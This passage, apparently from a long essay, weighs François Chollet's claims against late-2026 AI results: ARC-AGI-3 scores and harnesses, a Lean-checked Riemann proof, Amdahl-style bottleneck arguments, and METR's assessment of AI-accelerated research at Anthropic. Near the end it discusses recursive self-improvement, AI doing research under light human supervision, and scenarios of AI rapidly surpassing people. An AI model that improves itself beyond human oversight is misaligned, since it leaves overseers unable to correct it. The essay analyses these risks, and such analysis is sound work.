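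When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July the best verified score on the semi-private games was still only 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That month Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* how much scores depended on the harness, the software surrounding the model. Their harness made a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to the model, and a pair of Anthropic models reached 99%. Greenblatt had used the same basic approach two years earlier.

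In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much of this unaided. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it invented a compact, algebra-like notation for each game to record positions, lengths and planned moves. When it could also run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. This greatly weakens JWS's objection, since the model was now building the scaffolding that Greenblatt had built by hand.

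Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and mostly lets the model keep its train of thought between moves, as people do. Constantin (2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the harness with the higher score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The gap does show, however, that a good score still depends on how well a system manages its memory.

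The best scores by December 2026, again from Faisal, follow the same pattern.

| Model on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The number of actions Astra took is harder to reconcile with Chollet's old view than its scores are. ARC Prize had expected that even a successful AI would need far more trial and error than a person. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In terms of Chollet's formula, it reached the same skill from less experience. The formula also divides by prior knowledge, and a model of this size may have far more knowledge relevant to a simple game than a person does, so the result doesn't prove that Astra is more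 intelligent in his sense. But it rules out the idea that Astra becomes skilled only through enormous practice on the task.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had argued for nearly a decade that neural networks need explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) took the symbolic notation as a vindication. Chollet could say something similar about program synthesis. Both were right about what was missing, but neither can now maintain that the successors of GPT-4 can't supply it.

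### A date for AGI

Chollet's expectations changed as results came in. In June 2024 he told Carroll that nobody could predict when AGI would arrive. By December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems as important as the invention of language models, but maintained that AGI still required new ideas. In March 2026 Chollet put AGI at about 2030 or the early 2030s, only a few years later than the dates Patel's friends gave in 2024.

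The change is understandable given his criterion for AGI. He wrote in the o3 announcement that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, until o3. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 20 months until the contest's 85% threshold was reached, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months until Astra scored 99.9%. The pace has increased partly because developers now aim at these tests, but tests of this kind are clearly getting harder to make.

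In 2024, he also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years, and he expected GPT-5 to come out at the end of that year. The first forecast can't be checked until June 2029. GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of novelty

When a model solves a puzzle or wins a game, a sceptic can suspect that it met something similar in training. A famous unsolved problem leaves less room for that suspicion. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Linford (2026) reported in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that dozens of people ran the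 check themselves and that volunteers from the Lean community certified the proof within a day.

A system that could only fetch stored solutions could not have done this, because there was no solution to store. A commenter on Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) pointed to an announcement that a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, might have found a much shorter proof some months earlier. But that announcement appeared on the same day as the news of Alpöge's proof, so Masullo's work is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Chollet's claim that language models can't build a solution to an unfamiliar problem is therefore false for the systems of late 2026. His forecast that they would have little impact on science is also false, at least in mathematics.

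The weaker claim that he adopted after o3 has not been refuted, because a system that recombines known methods could in principle produce a very long proof without any new concepts. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the 17 million lines. Until they do, nobody can say how many are new.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize reads the proof as showing that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, but still lacks the ability to create new ideas, an "invention gap". ARC Prize plans to test for this ability with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

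Mathematics also suits these systems because proofs can be checked reliably. Chollet said in the o3 announcement that a search is only as good as whatever judges its results, and he worried that the judge might be unreliable. Lean avoids this problem by checking exactly whether a step is valid, just as the example pairs in an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle show whether a program works. Marcus likewise expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

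This leaves Chollet with a much narrower claim than he made to Patel. He distinguished then between familiar and new problems, but the distinction is now whether a problem comes with a reliable way to check solutions. AI research includes both kinds of problem. A computer can quickly measure whether a change makes a small network train faster, but finding out whether a new idea works at full size takes longer and sometimes requires a very expensive training run.

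## Would the world and the supply of data slow a self-improving machine?

A machine that is good at new problems may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, a factory to deliver chips or someone to collect data. Such limits were central to Chollet's 2017 essay, but few of his statements from 2023 to 2025 deal with them. Two from 2024 come closest. In the May statement that Willison recorded, he said that a shortage of papers isn't what holds research back, but he didn't say what does. In June he talked to Carroll about the cost of testing ideas and the shortage of new text. He didn't say in either case how far the same limits would slow a machine much more intelligent than a language model.

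### A ratio with an upper bound

In a post circulating by April 2026, Chollet proposed a limit on intelligence itself. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", he wrote, and people are wrong to picture it as a number that can rise forever, like height. The ratio reflects his 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency of turning experience into skill. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where more work makes little difference once the ball is almost round. Alex Towell quotes the post and argues against it in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

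Solomonoff induction supplies a theoretical bound of this kind. It is an idealised way of predicting that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives the most weight to the shortest. No real computer can run it, but it serves as a standard. The bound matters for an intelligence explosion only if people are already close to it, and Towell reads Chollet as saying that they are. If the best possible learner needs 10 examples to master a task and a person needs 12, machines can't improve on people by much, but if the person needs 1,000, there is room for a hundredfold gain.

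Nobody has measured that distance. In 2019 Chollet declined to treat human efficiency as a ceiling, and GPT-6 Astra used few moves on ARC-AGI-3, so some improvement beyond human efficiency may be possible.

Even a machine with the human ratio could do far more research than a human. The ratio determines how much a system learns from each experience, but not how many experiences it has in a day. Developers can also copy software. Ten thousand copies of a good researcher, each thinking ten times as fast, would do far more research than the original without being more intelligent in Chollet's sense. According to Towell, Chollet answers that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed, memory and recall from external tools. That may be true of recall, but a human researcher can't use tools to make thousands of copies of herself.

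Towell, who doesn't discuss copying, objects that notebooks and databases extend what people can store, not how much they can consider at once, which he puts at about seven items. Someone who writes down 500 variables still has to think about them a few at a time, and will miss a pattern that appears only when all 500 are taken together. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which solved a problem that people with supercomputers had worked on for decades without success. This is a good answer to the claim about tools, but AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, so it also supports Chollet's point that a powerful learner depends on the world for data. Towell also argues that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees weaknesses in human intelligence, which repeats the mistake Chollet made in 2017.

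So the bound on the ratio can't rule out an explosion, and Chollet still needs limits outside the machine.

### Self-improvement at Ndea

Chollet is also trying to build a machine that improves itself. His research laboratory, Ndea, works on program synthesis. He described its plans in a 2026 interview with Y Combinator, a startup investor. Ndea is using a new search method called "symbolic descent" to look for the shortest symbolic program that explains the data, instead of fitting a large network to it. Chollet expects such programs to need much less data, cost less to run and generalise better. He put the chance of success at about 10–15%.

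The system would keep a library of program parts. According to The Decoder, it would combine these parts into a program for each new problem and add any useful new abstraction to the library, making it better at the next one. Ndea wants to remove people from this loop.

That is recursive self-improvement but not necessarily an explosion, so it doesn't contradict his rejection of one. Ndea's aims are still in some tension with his argument about bottlenecks. He suggested in the interview that AGI might be fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large store of knowledge. If a system that small could learn from little data on modest hardware, experiments on improving it would be quick and cheap. Success at Ndea would therefore remove much of the waiting that he expects to slow AI research, although a biologist using the system would still have to wait for cells to grow.

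### What waiting costs

A simple calculation shows how strong the bottleneck argument can be. The numbers are invented. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 days of thinking and 40 of waiting for experiments, and AI makes the thinking ten times faster. The project now takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. If thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 40 days, so the speedup can never exceed 2.5. In general, when a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the total speedup is

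$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has discussed a similar ceiling for programming. If half of a programmer's time goes on work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up, even instant coding can at most double output.

The ceiling on research speed depends on whether better thinking also shortens the wait for experiments. If the AI also chooses experiments so well that the team needs only half as many, the project takes 6 + 20 = 26 days, and research goes about 3.8 times as fast. Chollet's argument therefore requires that the waiting is long and that better thinking can't shorten it much.

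Yudkowsky assumed a lot in his 2017 reply for MIRI when he guessed that thinking a thousand times faster might speed up progress fiftyfold. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if waiting takes up about 2% of research time at the start, or if the researchers find ways to avoid most of the waiting. In 2023 Yudkowsky dismissed Chollet as a technical opponent, saying he had already refuted Chollet's use of the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem has no bearing on how long experiments take.

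### Better software on the same chips

People who expect an explosion soon can reply that AI might keep improving its own software without relying on factories or laboratories, even if the supply of computing power stays fixed, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth made this argument in 2025, though not in response to Chollet. They say the process can run away only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, because software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which doubles the research effort again.

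To illustrate the condition with invented numbers again, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. If each doubling requires 1.4 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.4 / 2 = 8.4 months and the third takes 5.9. If each requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Software improves in both cases, but the improvement speeds up only in the first.

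This calculation treats twice as many researchers as twice the research effort. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and the argument holds that constant. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the computing power available for research. Twice the labour then produces only 1.46 times the progress. In the favourable case above, the second doubling takes about 11.5 months where it took 8.4 before, and the explosion has almost vanished.

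Greenblatt's formula is still more favourable to an explosion than Amdahl's law, since it has no ceiling. Ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times gives 12.6. Much of the dispute about bottlenecks is therefore about how far extra thinking can make up for missing computing power, which may change as the imbalance grows. A team with ten times more ideas than it can test can pick the best tenth, but picking without tests gets harder when it has a thousand times more.

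### Data that a machine can make for itself

In 2024 Chollet warned about the supply of text written by people. Developers have since got round part of the shortage in fields where a computer can check the answers. There, a model can attempt problems repeatedly and learn from its successful attempts, so it produces its own training data. A reader of Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects argued that mathematics offers an almost unlimited supply of such data, and expected coding and then physics to follow. Chollet told Y Combinator that coding agents succeed because of this kind of reliable feedback, and not necessarily because they are more intelligent.

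He may be right about the cause, but an explosion in AI research wouldn't require greater intelligence in his sense if enough of the work came with such feedback. Data remains scarce in fields where each new piece requires an experiment. A model can check a million proofs overnight, but it would have to wait five years to see how a drug affects patients over that time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

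The most direct evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) details the method. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

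METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

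*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes were more important in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

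The finding about bottlenecks is the most relevant to Chollet's case and one of the hardest to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where the kind of bottleneck Chollet describes is least likely to appear.

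Even so, the result surprised people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI.

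In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers to produce such a result. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If software previously supplied half the growth in capability and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra used a range of two to three times as fast. She assumed that labour and computing power matter equally to software research, so labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, she raised her estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

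The tenfold figure impressed Cotra because it is so large, but the calculation can equally well illustrate Chollet's point about friction. If she is right, AI has made researchers about ten times as productive but progress only about twice as fast, with the remaining factor of five lost to waiting for computing power and to harder problems. Friction on this scale slows the process a great deal, but it has not yet stopped AI from speeding up AI research.

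### What caused the acceleration?

Two critics accept that Anthropic has sped up but doubt that AI caused most of the speedup. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. When he allows for such an increase, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use computing power too. But it relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what the company did.

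Davidson argued in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour achieves little without extra computing power. But he assumed that the growth of computing power hadn't accelerated. If Anthropic did greatly increase its researchers' share of computing power, a believer in strict bottlenecks could explain the doubling quite easily.

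The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from the training method behind reasoning models a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found faster growth on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models.

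This explanation fits the public data well, and it fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI would probably have sped up a second time, since it also uses AI heavily in its research. METR attributed part of the late-2025 acceleration to other causes, but it saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't. The doubling is therefore better supported than the claim that AI caused 80% of it.

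### From faster research to an explosion

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and compress years of progress into months or less. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Alina Maria Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They cited Anthropic data in which AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

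These figures show work moving quickly from people to machines, which doesn't necessarily mean that research is getting faster. In the invented project above, the team would still wait 40 days even if AI did all the thinking. The authors were warning about a possibility, and their paper wasn't a reply to Chollet.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines AI taking over AI research during 2027 and then rapidly surpassing people. Mowshowitz judged METR's estimate to be several months ahead of the scenario. The blogger jefftk (2026) noted in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that, after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project estimated that an intelligence explosion would start in 2027. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

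Davidson is less sure. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but he has only moderately changed his view of what would follow. Computing power might run short later, and some algorithms may prove useful only in larger training runs, which fixed hardware can't provide. He thinks the process "could go either way". Even if gains don't compound, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

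Lambert, an AI researcher, expects progress to look closer to a straight line. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that models will do a growing share of the work on their successors, but that friction will cancel much of the gain. Agents are good at improving a single metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns, because a researcher gains a lot from three or four, few people can use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think up 300 useful tasks a day. People will also keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

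His point about supervision is strong as long as people assign the tasks. The rise from 1% to 26% in lightly supervised work suggests this limit is loosening, although Lambert expects models that manage other models to run into it too. His first friction is harder to dismiss, because METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear measures of success.

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that each step of progress needs exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to keep up the current pace. He also wrote that there was no sign of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR reported one at Anthropic.

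The doubling counts against that last claim, but a loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to run away. Suppose, for simplicity, that every gain in AI produces a further gain half its size. One unit of progress from outside the loop then leads to another half, a quarter and so on, for a total of two, so progress doubles and stays there. If each gain produced a further gain of only a tenth to a fifth of its size, which is one simple way to read Naam's estimate, the total would rise by 11 to 25%. METR's figures suggest a stronger loop than that, if AI really is the main cause, but they don't show whether the next gain will be larger than the last.
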